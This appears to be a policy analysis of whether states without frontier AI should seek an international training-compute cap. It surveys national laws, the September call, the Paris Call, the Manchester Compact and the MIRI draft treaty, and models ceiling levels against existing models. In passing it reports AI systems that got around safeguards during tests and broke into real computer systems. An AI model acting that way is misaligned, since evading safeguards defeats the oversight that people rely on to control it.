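Someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely will see a cap mostly as a delay to AI's benefits. A person who puts the chance at one in ten, and thinks a cap would remove much of that risk, will see access as worthwhile but think it does nothing about the worst danger. They may also disagree about whether the politics can change. Leicht treats American refusal to accept a cap as close to permanent, while supporters of a cap hope that an accident or new evidence could change minds in Washington and Beijing.

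Timing matters just as much. Leicht estimates that a large data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build and that his joint frontier model would take four years. If AI takes over most AI research within two years, a country that starts negotiating for access now may get it just as the supplier stops needing that country's help. The country's influence over a cap would also be shrinking, so it would have to use that influence early.

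If the change takes fifteen years, seeking access first makes more sense. The country could use the models to strengthen its economy and defences, and Leicht thinks middle powers in a strong enough position might one day influence how others develop AI. The country could ask for a cap then, with more bargaining power and better evidence of the danger.

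## What these governments have asked for and put into law

In the autumn of 2026, governments without frontier AI signed several joint declarations about its dangers, but they did not ask for a training cap in any of them. Researchers have also found no such cap in the laws they have mapped from these countries. Most of the restrictions legislators have passed cover what people do with AI, while diplomats have mainly asked for tests of new models and warnings when something goes wrong.

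### What twenty jurisdictions forbid

Schwab and colleagues compiled the most detailed record of the law. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched the statutes, official guidance, strategies and pending bills of nineteen countries and the EU for anything aimed at general-purpose AI. They found 101 texts, broke them into 382 provisions, and recorded who must do what under each one and whether the duty is legally binding. When a completed search turned up nothing, they counted the absence as a finding. They left out defence and national security because governments often regulate those fields in secret, and outsiders can't tell a secret rule from no rule. They chose the twenty jurisdictions partly for regional spread and partly for the languages they could read, so the totals don't represent all non-frontier states.

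Of the 382 provisions, 127 forbid something. Ninety forbid a use of AI, such as scraping facial images. Another 24 forbid a capability, meaning something a system can do, whoever uses it. The remaining 13 forbid a harmful outcome, whether or not anyone intended it. About half the bans on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities, or about five across the twenty jurisdictions.

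Nineteen of the 24 capability bans come from the United Arab Emirates, Australia and India. None of the 127 prohibitions sets a capability threshold, such as a test score, at which it takes effect.

Few of these rules address the dangers behind most proposals for a cap. Schwab and colleagues found one prohibition on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on the ability to carry out cyberattacks. They found more on loss of control, but nearly three-quarters of those come from Emirati ethics documents, which tell developers that AI should not hurt or deceive people on its own initiative. The Australian state of New South Wales addresses loss of control with limits on self-replication and a switch that can stop a system at once, and India's guidelines call for a person to approve critical actions. These rules would be hard to combine in a treaty because no two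 share a threshold or trigger.

The EU comes closest to limiting dangerous abilities. Providers of the largest models must test them by trying to make them misbehave and assess the serious risks they pose. A code of practice lists loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction among these risks, and companies that sign it agree not to go ahead while a risk is unacceptable. This is a kind of ceiling, but each company decides what counts as acceptable, and the detailed commitments bind only those that sign.

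South Korea's law also uses a compute threshold, but its extra duties apply only to models above it that are state of the art and could do severe harm. In the EU, a provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Crossing the threshold does not make a model illegal in either place.

### How much the laws reveal

These governments' laws are poor evidence of how much they worry about catastrophes or what they would want from a treaty. A Kenyan ban on training runs above 10^26 operations would change nothing in Kenya or California, so the Kenyan parliament has no reason to pass one, even if it would welcome a treaty.

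The count also leaves out a lot of relevant law. Hacking a hospital is a crime in most countries whether or not the hacker uses AI, but Schwab and colleagues included only texts that deal with general-purpose AI or its particular risks. They excluded defence matters, which probably include some rules on weapons. They also stopped collecting on 30 July, before the wave of AI-assisted attacks and Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which drew public attention to the danger of extinction.

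South Africa shows that a country's laws can be a misleading guide to what its government wants. The researchers found nothing there that met their test, and the government had withdrawn its draft AI policy in April. Five months later, President Cyril Ramaphosa signed an international statement calling for control of frontier AI.

The laws give some evidence of what governments are willing to give up. Any government could forbid companies to sell a model that gives novices real help with a biological weapon. Almost none has tried, though such a ban wouldn't stop an attack from abroad. One likely reason is that a country that enforced the ban strictly might lose access to the best models. Another is that most governments couldn't enforce it at all. Schwab and colleagues found that 56% of the prohibitions don't specify who would notice a breach. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates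 AI models, but only the EU's has the power to act on what it finds.

Most of the rules apply to companies and agencies that use AI rather than to those that build it. Schwab and colleagues point out that these states have already shifted towards governing how people deploy AI, as Leicht recommends. They may have done so because deployers are the only companies they can reach.

Declarations, by contrast, may overstate how much a government would accept, because a prime minister can sign one without asking parliament or annoying any local company. But declarations can cover what happens in other countries, so they are a better guide to what governments want from a treaty.

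### The September call

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published on 21 September, is the declaration that comes closest to a cap. Leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed the first version. The countries included most of the Nordics, Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, as well as Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. By the next day 21 countries had signed, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Britain, France, Japan, India, Brazil and Nigeria were not among the first signers, though the statement stayed open for others to join.

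The signers mention AI systems that got around safeguards during tests and broke into real computer systems. They call on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also want UN members to consider creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

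The signers have asked for thresholds and verification, which a training cap would also need, but they haven't asked for a cap. Under their proposal, training a model past the threshold would lead only to a meeting. The meeting might still be useful, because small states would hear of the danger early and could demand restrictions, but each frontier power could refuse.

### What changed in Paris

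Seven weeks later President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signers: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. According to the Canadian page, the declaration was still open to endorsements, which probably explains why the Dutch list has more governments.

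The United States did not sign the declaration, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists China, Google and Meta as other non-signatories and notes that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

The Paris signers explicitly name misuse and loss of control, and promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that escape control. Developers commit to having a way to shut their models down, even during training and internal use. This commitment covers unreleased models, but the company decides when to shut a model down.

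Five of the first six governments to sign in Paris had also signed the September call, but they gave up, or at least left out, some of its demands when the companies joined them. They had wanted mandatory testing before release, but in Paris the developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The governments kept the promise of strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise in the text. They dropped the capability thresholds and the international institution, and the signers will instead explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for sharing information about incidents would help.

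The Dutch text and the French presidency's page, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the same sentence in the Canadian version doesn't. The difference may only be left over from an earlier draft.

Policymakers recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including when the harm crosses borders. This matters especially to countries that host no developer. If a court in Oslo could make a Californian company pay for an accident, the company would have to take some of Norway's losses into account in its decisions. Compensation would be of little use, however, after a catastrophe that also destroyed the company.

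### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027 and wants to use it to agree the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can see when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
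- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The first guardrail addresses loss of control, and the fourth covers misuse, among other things. None of the four limits how large or capable a model may be.

Burnham announced the guardrails on the day the AI Security Institute published its letter, and said that recursive self-improvement was bringing the world to a "dangerous tipping point". If he is right, reports and outside checks would help governments see the danger coming, but someone would still have to stop the training, and the compact has no rule for that yet. It could get one later, because the institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami.

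The request may be deliberately modest, because opening with a demand for a cap might lose American support at once. In September Burnham presented Britain as an "honest broker" with good relations in Brussels, Washington and Beijing. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham didn't want to be a "doom-monger" and planned to assure President Trump that Britain would take a measured approach.

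The British budget fits the earlier argument that a country with good defenders gains more from defence than from a cap on misuse. The government has added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which may be the most useful part of the plan for governments with no evaluators of their own.

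### Guterres's one-year deadline

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, doesn't speak for any government, but nearly all the UN's members are states without frontier models. On 16 September he listed "runaway artificial intelligence" among three existential threats to the world. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he dismissed voluntary pauses that are isolated, impossible to verify and unevenly applied. He added that "we need more than good intentions" if people believe development should slow when the risks become too great.

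UN Secretary-General António Guterres has not asked for a binding limit, although his proposals sound like preparation for one. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he urged countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested they start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)).

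The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify the risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in the same speech he repeated his call for negotiations on a legally binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. He is willing to ask for binding rules, so he may have held back on frontier AI because he thinks governments aren't ready, or that they first need a shared way to measure the danger.

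### Which dangers the texts name

| Text | Misuse | Loss of control | Dominance by one state | Nearest thing to a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September call | Not by name | Yes | No | A body that convenes states at capability thresholds |
| Paris Call | Cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction | Yes | No | Developers able to shut down a model in training |
| Guterres's speeches | Armed groups, cyberspace, life sciences | Yes | No | A remark that slowing down would take more than good intentions |
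| Barbados summit | AI risks in general | Yes | No | Support for an initiative to keep frontier AI under human control |
| Manchester Compact | "Bad actors" | Yes | No | People able to intervene when AI goes wrong |

Loss of control is the only danger that appears in every row. This fits the argument that outsiders bear this risk without any say in it. Loss of control is also the easiest danger to raise politely, because a government can warn about runaway AI without accusing anyone of bad intentions.

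No text mentions the danger that a controlled superintelligence would let one state overrule the others, although a cap to prevent this would best fit the interests of states without frontier models. Guterres told the Security Council that "power on this scale cannot go unaccountable", but he was talking about companies. Burnham said that elected governments should shape the future of AI, but did not specify which governments.

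An American ally could hardly ask Washington to sign a declaration that treats an American victory as the threat. Some ministers may also not believe that superintelligence is near. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, avoided the question when asked in September whether AI poses an existential risk. "We take all the risks seriously," he replied, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026).

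### Canada spends on independence

Canadian policy suggests that governments do fear dominance, but deal with it through industrial policy. *Canada's AI Playbook*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes how Canada gave up on a single AI law. The government proposed one in 2022, critics found it vague, and it died when Parliament closed its session in January 2025. The government now builds computing power under Canadian control, legislates against particular harms, and joins different coalitions for different issues.

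David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, said the country doesn't want to depend on the giant cloud companies "south of the border". He called the gap in computing power between a few companies and every government "the real digital divide". Prime Minister Mark Carney has warned of countries being "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers". A trade war with the United States and the June cut-off of Anthropic's models have made the concern more pressing. Canada is worried about domination, though more through cloud computing and tariffs than through superintelligence.

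The spending shows the same priorities. Canada has committed C$2 billion to computing power, and its national strategy gave the safety institute C$50 million, one-fortieth as much. Canada and Germany will also invest up to C$300 million in LawZero, which the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI. Even if Canada paid all of that, its safety funding would be less than a fifth of its funding for computing power. This comparison slightly overstates the difference in priority, because chips cost far more than researchers.

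Canada has signed both the September call and the Paris Call, so it is willing to ask for international oversight. It hasn't asked for a cap in either. Because Canada tends to form a separate coalition for each issue, it could fairly easily join one that asked for a cap.

### What developing countries have asked for

The Barbados summit gives a good idea of what smaller and poorer states want. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. The participants wanted governments, companies and philanthropies to give countries a basic amount of computing power through regional pools of chips. They also wanted stronger institutions for managing AI risks, particularly in the Global South. According to Xinhua, the summit's declaration, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges more investment in the Global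 South's AI capacity.

On catastrophic risk, participants in Bridgetown urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The request for chips gave delegates a rough idea of what to ask donors for, but this request was much less specific and included no limit they could propose to laboratories.

The two requests could conflict, depending on the level of the cap. Suppose, for illustration, that a Caribbean pool had 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At the speed given earlier, the pool would need about three years to perform 10^26 operations, so a cap at that level would hardly affect it. A cap of 10^24 would stop a training run after eleven days. Mottley could therefore support a high cap and still aim to build AI locally, but a low cap meant to prevent misuse would restrict the pool she wants.

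Developing countries' proposed laws also go beyond asking for access. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have all drafted bills that would make companies assess the risks of their models, though none has passed. Brazil's has been before the legislature for more than three years, and Chile's government, in office since March, has not supported the bill it inherited. Kenya's would create a commissioner with enforcement powers. Like the signers in Paris, these governments want evidence about what foreign models can do.

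Brazil and India have concentrated on harms that people can already see. Brazil has more binding provisions on general-purpose AI than any other jurisdiction in the sample except the EU. These provisions are in criminal law, election rules and rules for courts, and cover harms such as fake campaign videos. India's guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents and promise no penalty for reporting one, so that companies have less reason to hide their mistakes.

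Governments in the South and the North care about both development and catastrophe. Kenya and South Africa signed the September call before Britain or France had, and Sierra Leone is on the longer list in Paris. The September signers, including Germany and Denmark, also wrote that oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. Rich countries such as Canada also spend heavily on their own access, and have been no more willing than poorer ones to ask for a cap.

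Poorer states have also had less chance to influence the texts. Cameroon and Ghana, for example, joined the committee behind the Council of Europe's AI treaty as observers in 2025, after the other members had adopted the text. Ghana's government would probably distrust a cap that a few rich countries drafted in the same way, whatever its merits. Okolo and Raji (2026), whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, document how international AI governance pushes aside the priorities of the "Global Majority", meaning most of the world outside the rich Western countries. They see national and regional strategies as the most promising way to change this.

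### Red lines by the end of 2026

Campaigners have asked for more than any of these governments has. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked states to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibitions that inspectors could verify. Its organisers are The Future Society, the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence and CeSIA, the group that later criticised the Paris Call. They define a red line as a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to allow under any circumstances.

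Schwab and colleagues report that the campaign's workshops converged on six areas: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and lethal autonomous weapons. The organisers want independent experts to test models before release and an international body to audit the results. A developer would have to show that its model lacks the forbidden ability.

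Like the governments' own texts, this covers misuse and loss of control but leaves out dominance. Unlike a training cap, it would let a company train a model of any size as long as the model crossed none of the lines, so a hospital or a start-up could keep getting better tools. But a test before release would come too late for an AI that escaped during training, and would never happen if a state used a superintelligence against others without putting it on the market.

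The governments' joint texts, the September call and the Paris Call, do not mention the campaign or its deadline, and neither contains the kind of prohibition it wants. The September signers came closest by expressing interest in capability thresholds, but that interest is absent from the Paris Call.

Fewer than four weeks remain before the deadline, and negotiators would have few national laws to copy. Of the prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found, only 43% fall within the campaign's six areas, and most of those concern manipulation and children's safety. An expert workshop in February concluded that red lines would need agreed thresholds, a verification system and a coalition of states willing to push for them. The September signers could be the start of such a coalition. They would still have to agree on how much help an AI may give with a pathogen and how independent of human control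 it may be. No national law in the sample sets a figure for either that they could start from.

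## Whether a cap would shut latecomers out for good

If the September signers formed a coalition for a training cap, critics at home would object that it could make the present ranking of countries permanent. When the cap took effect, American and Chinese companies would already have models that exceeded it, along with the chips and staff to train more. If the treaty let them keep all of this but banned new training runs above the cap, a company in São Paulo or Riyadh could never build what its rivals already had.

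The ratio L/C is a rough measure of how far behind a cap would keep latecomers, where L is the number of operations used to train the leader's largest existing model and C is the treaty's ceiling. If L is 4 × 10^26 and C is 10^25, the leader keeps a 40-to-1 advantage in training compute, because latecomers can't go above C. A ceiling at or above L locks in no advantage. Better training methods would shrink the gap over time. The fear of being shut out for good is therefore justified if the ceiling is well below the compute used for the leaders' existing models, the treaty also stops research into better methods, and it has no end date.

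### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the obvious precedent. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a device before 1 January 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons.

The other members received two promises in return. Article IV confirms their right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and requires countries with the technology to help them use it. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and an end to the arms race. Neither promise has a deadline. More than fifty years later, all five still have nuclear weapons, although the United States and Russia have far fewer than at the height of the Cold War.

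The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which a majority of members could extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. Under fixed periods, states without nuclear weapons could have used each renewal to demand progress on disarmament. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. The states without nuclear weapons got a stronger review process and a list of disarmament goals, but they could no longer threaten to withhold renewal.

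India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It objected that the treaty used an arbitrary date to divide the world into two permanent classes, and that only one class had to give anything up immediately. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven years too late to count as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. Indian officials later called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". Other countries restricted nuclear trade with India for decades because it stayed out, but India built the weapons, and in 2008 the main exporting countries relaxed their restrictions for it.

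A cap on AI capabilities could deprive latecomers of more than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did. A country without nuclear weapons can still generate nuclear power, because a reactor and a bomb are different machines. But the AI model that could help automate dangerous research might be the same one that designs medicines, so a rule against building it would prevent both uses.

### What the MIRI draft would freeze

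*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, is the most detailed text to test the fear against. It takes its preamble and the form of its first article from the nuclear treaty. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

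Training a Hindi language model with 7 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens of text takes about 10^23 operations. Under the draft, an Indian or American start-up would need a Chinese inspector's signature to train it. This makes the draft more even-handed than the nuclear treaty, whose compulsory inspections apply only to states without nuclear weapons.

The inequality comes from how the draft treats old models. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models were already above the ceiling, and their owners could keep running them, though nobody could improve an old model with more than 10^23 operations of further training. Members could use models they hadn't trained only if the owner agreed. Continued access to existing AI therefore means that companies may keep selling it, and Washington could still cut off foreign customers, as it did in June 2026.

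Open-weight models make the frozen gap smaller than L/C suggests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates in its *Data Insights* that the best open-weight models are six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. A country that downloaded them before a freeze would stay about half a year behind the released frontier in that field, and might be further behind in others.

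The draft would also ban research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. At the slowest rate of improvement mentioned earlier, threefold a year, a developer limited to 10^25 training operations could match a current model trained with 4.6 × 10^26 in about three and a half years, if it had access to the new methods. A working research ban would prevent this. Latecomers therefore face a conflict, because the ban that keeps the ceiling effective against dangerous models would also make their exclusion last.

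### Who would decide

An Executive Council of the United States and China would run the agreement. Both would have to consent to every new decision, and either could veto the technical staff. Together they could amend the entire treaty without asking anyone else. Other members could recommend amendments, attend a review conference every three years, and join some of the Council's discussions if invited.

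The draft allows the Council to add members, possibly including states with significant power or leverage over AI. But MIRI's *Summary* describes its membership as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the two founders. MIRI compares the Council to the board that oversees nuclear inspections, but that board is more inclusive, with 35 members, most of them without nuclear weapons. Amending the nuclear treaty, which India rejected, also requires a majority of all its parties, so the MIRI draft offers latecomers less of a say than that treaty does.

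The Council would also control who could make chips. Sales of AI chips between members would normally go through, but sales of the machines that make them would need the Council's consensus, because a country might build a chip industry and then leave. India, for example, could not equip an AI chip plant with machines from the Netherlands unless China consented. The two founders could limit the world's annual output of AI chips as well.

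### Staying out

A state that refused the MIRI agreement would have much less freedom than India, which could refuse the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and still build a bomb. Members would normally refuse to sell the state AI chips or the equipment to make them. At first it could still rent chips in member countries under supervision, though MIRI suggests members could end this too. If it seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members could sabotage the project or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.

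Leaving would be nearly as hard, because a state would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The same rule would apply to the United States and China, but it is difficult to see who could enforce it against them.

In a LessWrong post on states that stay outside, MIRI also offers inducements. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work, and richer members would help poorer ones with technology and costs. These offers resemble Article IV of the nuclear treaty. However, a government in Hanoi would find a detailed list of penalties in the draft treaty, while none of its fifteen articles obliges the founders to provide any of these benefits.

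### Seven models under three ceilings

The number of developers a cap would exclude depends heavily on its level. The table compares published estimates with three possible ceilings. The DeepSeek figure comes from the MIRI draft, and the others, except Cohere's, come from Epoch AI.

| Model and developer | Estimated operations | Multiple of 10^24 | Multiple of 10^25 | Multiple of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
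| Grok-3, xAI (United States) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460 | 46 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (United States) | 1.5 × 10^26 | 150 | 15 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.5, OpenAI (United States) | 6.4 × 10^25 | 64 | 6.4 | Below |
| DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek (China) | 4 × 10^24 | 4 | Below | Below |
| Mistral Large 2, Mistral (France) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 | 2.1 | Below |
| Metabrain, Aramco (Saudi Arabia) | 1.1 × 10^25 | 11 | 1.1 | Below |
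| Command R+, Cohere (Canada) | 2 to 9 × 10^24 | 2 to 9 | Below | Below |

Cohere has not published how much text it trained Command R+ on, so its row is a rough estimate. The model has 104 billion parameters. Other developers trained models of that period on about 3.5 to 15 trillion tokens, which would give between 2.2 × 10^24 and 9.4 × 10^24 training operations.

All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, so the companies can do more now than the table shows. Epoch AI calls the Claude figure speculative and the Mistral and Aramco figures low-precision. Aramco's Metabrain is estimated at 10% above the middle ceiling but may actually be below it.

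A cap of 10^26 FLOP on training compute would restrict xAI and probably Anthropic first. Mistral could still train a model with nearly five times the compute it used for Large 2, and Aramco could train one with nine times the compute it used for Metabrain.

A cap of 10^25 FLOP would affect the leading American companies and Mistral at once, and perhaps Aramco. Mistral's next model would have to use less than half the compute of Large 2. xAI's next model could use at most 1/46 of Grok-3's compute, though xAI would still own Grok-3. Cohere would have some room to grow, and so would DeepSeek if it kept its training runs as small as R1's. Of the 33 models Epoch AI had identified above 10^25 FLOP, only three came from outside the United States and China: two from Mistral and one from Aramco.

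Under MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, all seven models would be too large to train again. A start-up in a country with no AI industry could use at most 1/460 of Grok-3's training compute, while Mistral could keep Large 2, which used about 1/22. A low cap would therefore also create a second tier of countries that trained sizeable models just before the deadline, above those that had not yet begun. Governments that expected such a treaty would have a reason to rush through a large training run first.

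### The ceiling each danger implies

A cap meant to prevent misuse would need to limit training to about 10^24 operations or fewer. The autumn's attackers often chose cheap open-weight models, and DeepSeek trained a strong one, R1, with 4 × 10^24 operations nearly two years ago. Such a low limit would restrict even Cohere, so latecomers have the most reason to fear exclusion when a cap targets misuse.

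For loss of control, the right ceiling is probably around 10^25 training operations, though this is a guess. According to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, so a ceiling of 10^26 would have allowed them. Mistral would be among the first companies affected by a ceiling of 10^25, although Cohere might not be.

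A cap meant to prevent superintelligence could in principle be set at 10^26 FLOP of training compute or higher, which would leave most non-frontier developers free to grow for some years. According to Epoch AI, Grok-3 became the first model above 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, and if past trends continue there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A few of those would presumably come from countries that have no models of that size now.

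But MIRI's target is superintelligence too, and it chose 10^24 to leave a wide safety margin. The size of that margin matters more to a latecomer than the danger named in the treaty's title. A government that wants a higher ceiling has to accept a smaller margin or get the same safety another way, such as through tests during training.

### Exclusion without a treaty

Latecomers also face exclusion without a cap. In January 2025 the American government announced a rule that required licences for exports of advanced AI chips worldwide and put controls on the weights of closed models (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). Foreign governments had no vote on the rule or on the next administration's announcement in May 2025 that it would not enforce it (Quartz, 2026).

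Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that controls exports, explains that Chinese companies could otherwise get around the limits on shipments by renting the same chips in a third country.

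The rule goes further for five countries that train no frontier models. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because Washington fears the chips will end up in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) notes an exception for qualifying US-headquartered buyers. A qualifying American company can therefore build a data centre in Brazil without a licence, but a Brazilian company needs one for the same chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, expects much closer scrutiny of sales to foreign data centres. Washington may approve most licence applications, but it can also change its mind about them.

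The MIRI agreement might make it easier for these five countries to buy chips. Sales between members would have a presumption of approval, whether the buyer was Brazilian or American. In return, owners would have to accept inspection of every cluster larger than sixteen H100s and a limit on what they could train. A Brazilian bank that only wants to run existing models might prefer the treaty, but a laboratory that hopes to compete with Anthropic would not.

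Even without a cap, few laboratories outside the two leading countries could compete soon. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI used about 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that Google and Meta owned about a third. These shares overlap somewhat because Google rents chips to Anthropic.

Whether a cap makes exclusion worse depends on what a country would have done without it. Suppose the leader's largest training run is ten times the latecomer's. If the leader's runs grow fourfold a year and the latecomer's threefold, the gap after five years is 42 to 1. If the latecomer's runs grow fivefold a year instead, the gap narrows to about 3 to 1. A treaty that froze the gap at 10 to 1 would protect the latecomer in the first case and hold it back in the second.

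France, South Korea, Japan and the Gulf states arguably have a chance of catching up. Most other countries clearly don't, and if AI research starts to speed itself up, almost none will. Under a cap, the governments of countries with no such chance would give up a right to catch up that they would probably never have used. That right still has some value, since few people in 1968 would have expected India to become a nuclear power with the trading privileges it has today.

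### Equal ceilings and shared benefits

The simplest remedy is to apply one ceiling to everyone, as the MIRI draft does. This answers half of India's objection, because the United States and China would have to stop large training runs immediately instead of promising to negotiate a stop. But the draft doesn't restrict the models that the leaders have already trained.

A stricter treaty could require owners to retire models above the ceiling, much as the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Retiring every model above 10^25 would bring L/C down to 1 in public use, but hospitals and businesses everywhere would lose the AI they now rely on, and inspectors would struggle to prove that nobody had kept a copy. Countries given lower limits may also leave the treaty. The naval treaty allowed Japan a smaller fleet than Britain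 or the United States, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw.

Latecomers would do better to ask for access to the old models. The treaty could oblige owners to sell every released model to customers in all member states on the same terms, except where a model posed a serious risk of misuse. It could also require the coalition to reserve part of its computing power for poorer members, which MIRI proposes only as an inducement. The misuse exception would cause trouble, because exporters under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have often withheld enrichment technology on the grounds that it can serve a weapons programme as well as a power plant, and American officials could say much the same about almost any strong model. An independent panel would have to rule on refusals, or owners could use the exception to avoid their obligation to sell.

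### Votes for the others

MIRI keeps its Council small so that it can act quickly, and this reasoning has some merit. Suppose each member independently approves nine out of ten sensible proposals. A council of two that needs unanimity passes 81% of them. Adding five members, each with a veto, lowers that to 48%.

The other five members wouldn't need vetoes, however. If proposals required the consent of both founders and a majority of the other five, about 80% would pass, almost the same share as if only the founders had to consent. The five could then stop a change that most of them opposed, such as a lower ceiling that spared the leaders' existing products. Emergency changes could still take effect at once for thirty days, as in the draft.

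The founders may care more about losing control under this arrangement than about the small loss of speed. Non-frontier states would also have to agree on who got the five seats. The Netherlands and South Korea have an obvious claim because of their chip industries, but a council chosen by industrial strength would leave out most of the countries that fear exclusion.

### When the cap would end

The MIRI agreement would have unlimited duration from the first day, so latecomers would never get the chance that members of the nuclear treaty had in 1995 to decide whether to extend it. MIRI thinks the restrictions could end only after researchers had built a record, over several years, of solving problems in controlling AI. A single, globally monitored project to develop AI might also be needed. These conditions are in the commentary on the agreement, not in the agreement itself.

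*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys earlier treaties on arms control, biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer, and finds that none sets criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. Most only explain how a single state can leave. Some had a fixed term, but a fixed term ends whether or not the danger has passed. A clause for relaxing the limits in an AI treaty would therefore need to be largely new.

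Finke distinguishes a termination condition, which ends the agreement, from a relaxation condition, which only raises the cap. Finke then assesses several possible conditions. A fixed date is easy to verify but is a poor indicator of whether larger models have become safe. Progress in safety research and in society's defences is a more accurate test, but governments would argue about whether there had been enough. A council of experts could decide, though states might not accept its judgement on something so important.

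The paper recommends a compromise in which the agreement would last five years while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing it. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This gives latecomers a second chance to bargain once they have seen how the cap works. But Finke also suggests that a subset of the members could decide if unanimity proved too hard, and a subset of two would recreate the MIRI Council.

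Finke's withdrawal clause is less attractive to latecomers. It would let a state leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a country outside the agreement getting enough chips to train a model at the ceiling. The notice period is short so that the members have time to stay ahead of that country. If an outsider such as Indonesia came close to catching up, the leaders could then drop the cap and pull away again. Finke assumes that the members are NATO and China, and would recommend no such clause if every capable state had joined. This gives latecomers a good reason to join early.

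A sudden end to the cap would also favour the leaders. They could keep buying chips during the cap to run their existing models, then use them all for training when it expired. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Five more years at that rate would multiply that quarterly computing power by almost 100, and most of the chips would probably go to the same few companies.

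Raising the cap in steps would help latecomers more. A company with 10,000 H100s could reach 10^26 operations in about sixteen weeks, so a French or Korean developer could reach that step only a few months after the Americans. Each step would have to last long enough for slower developers to catch up, perhaps a year or two.

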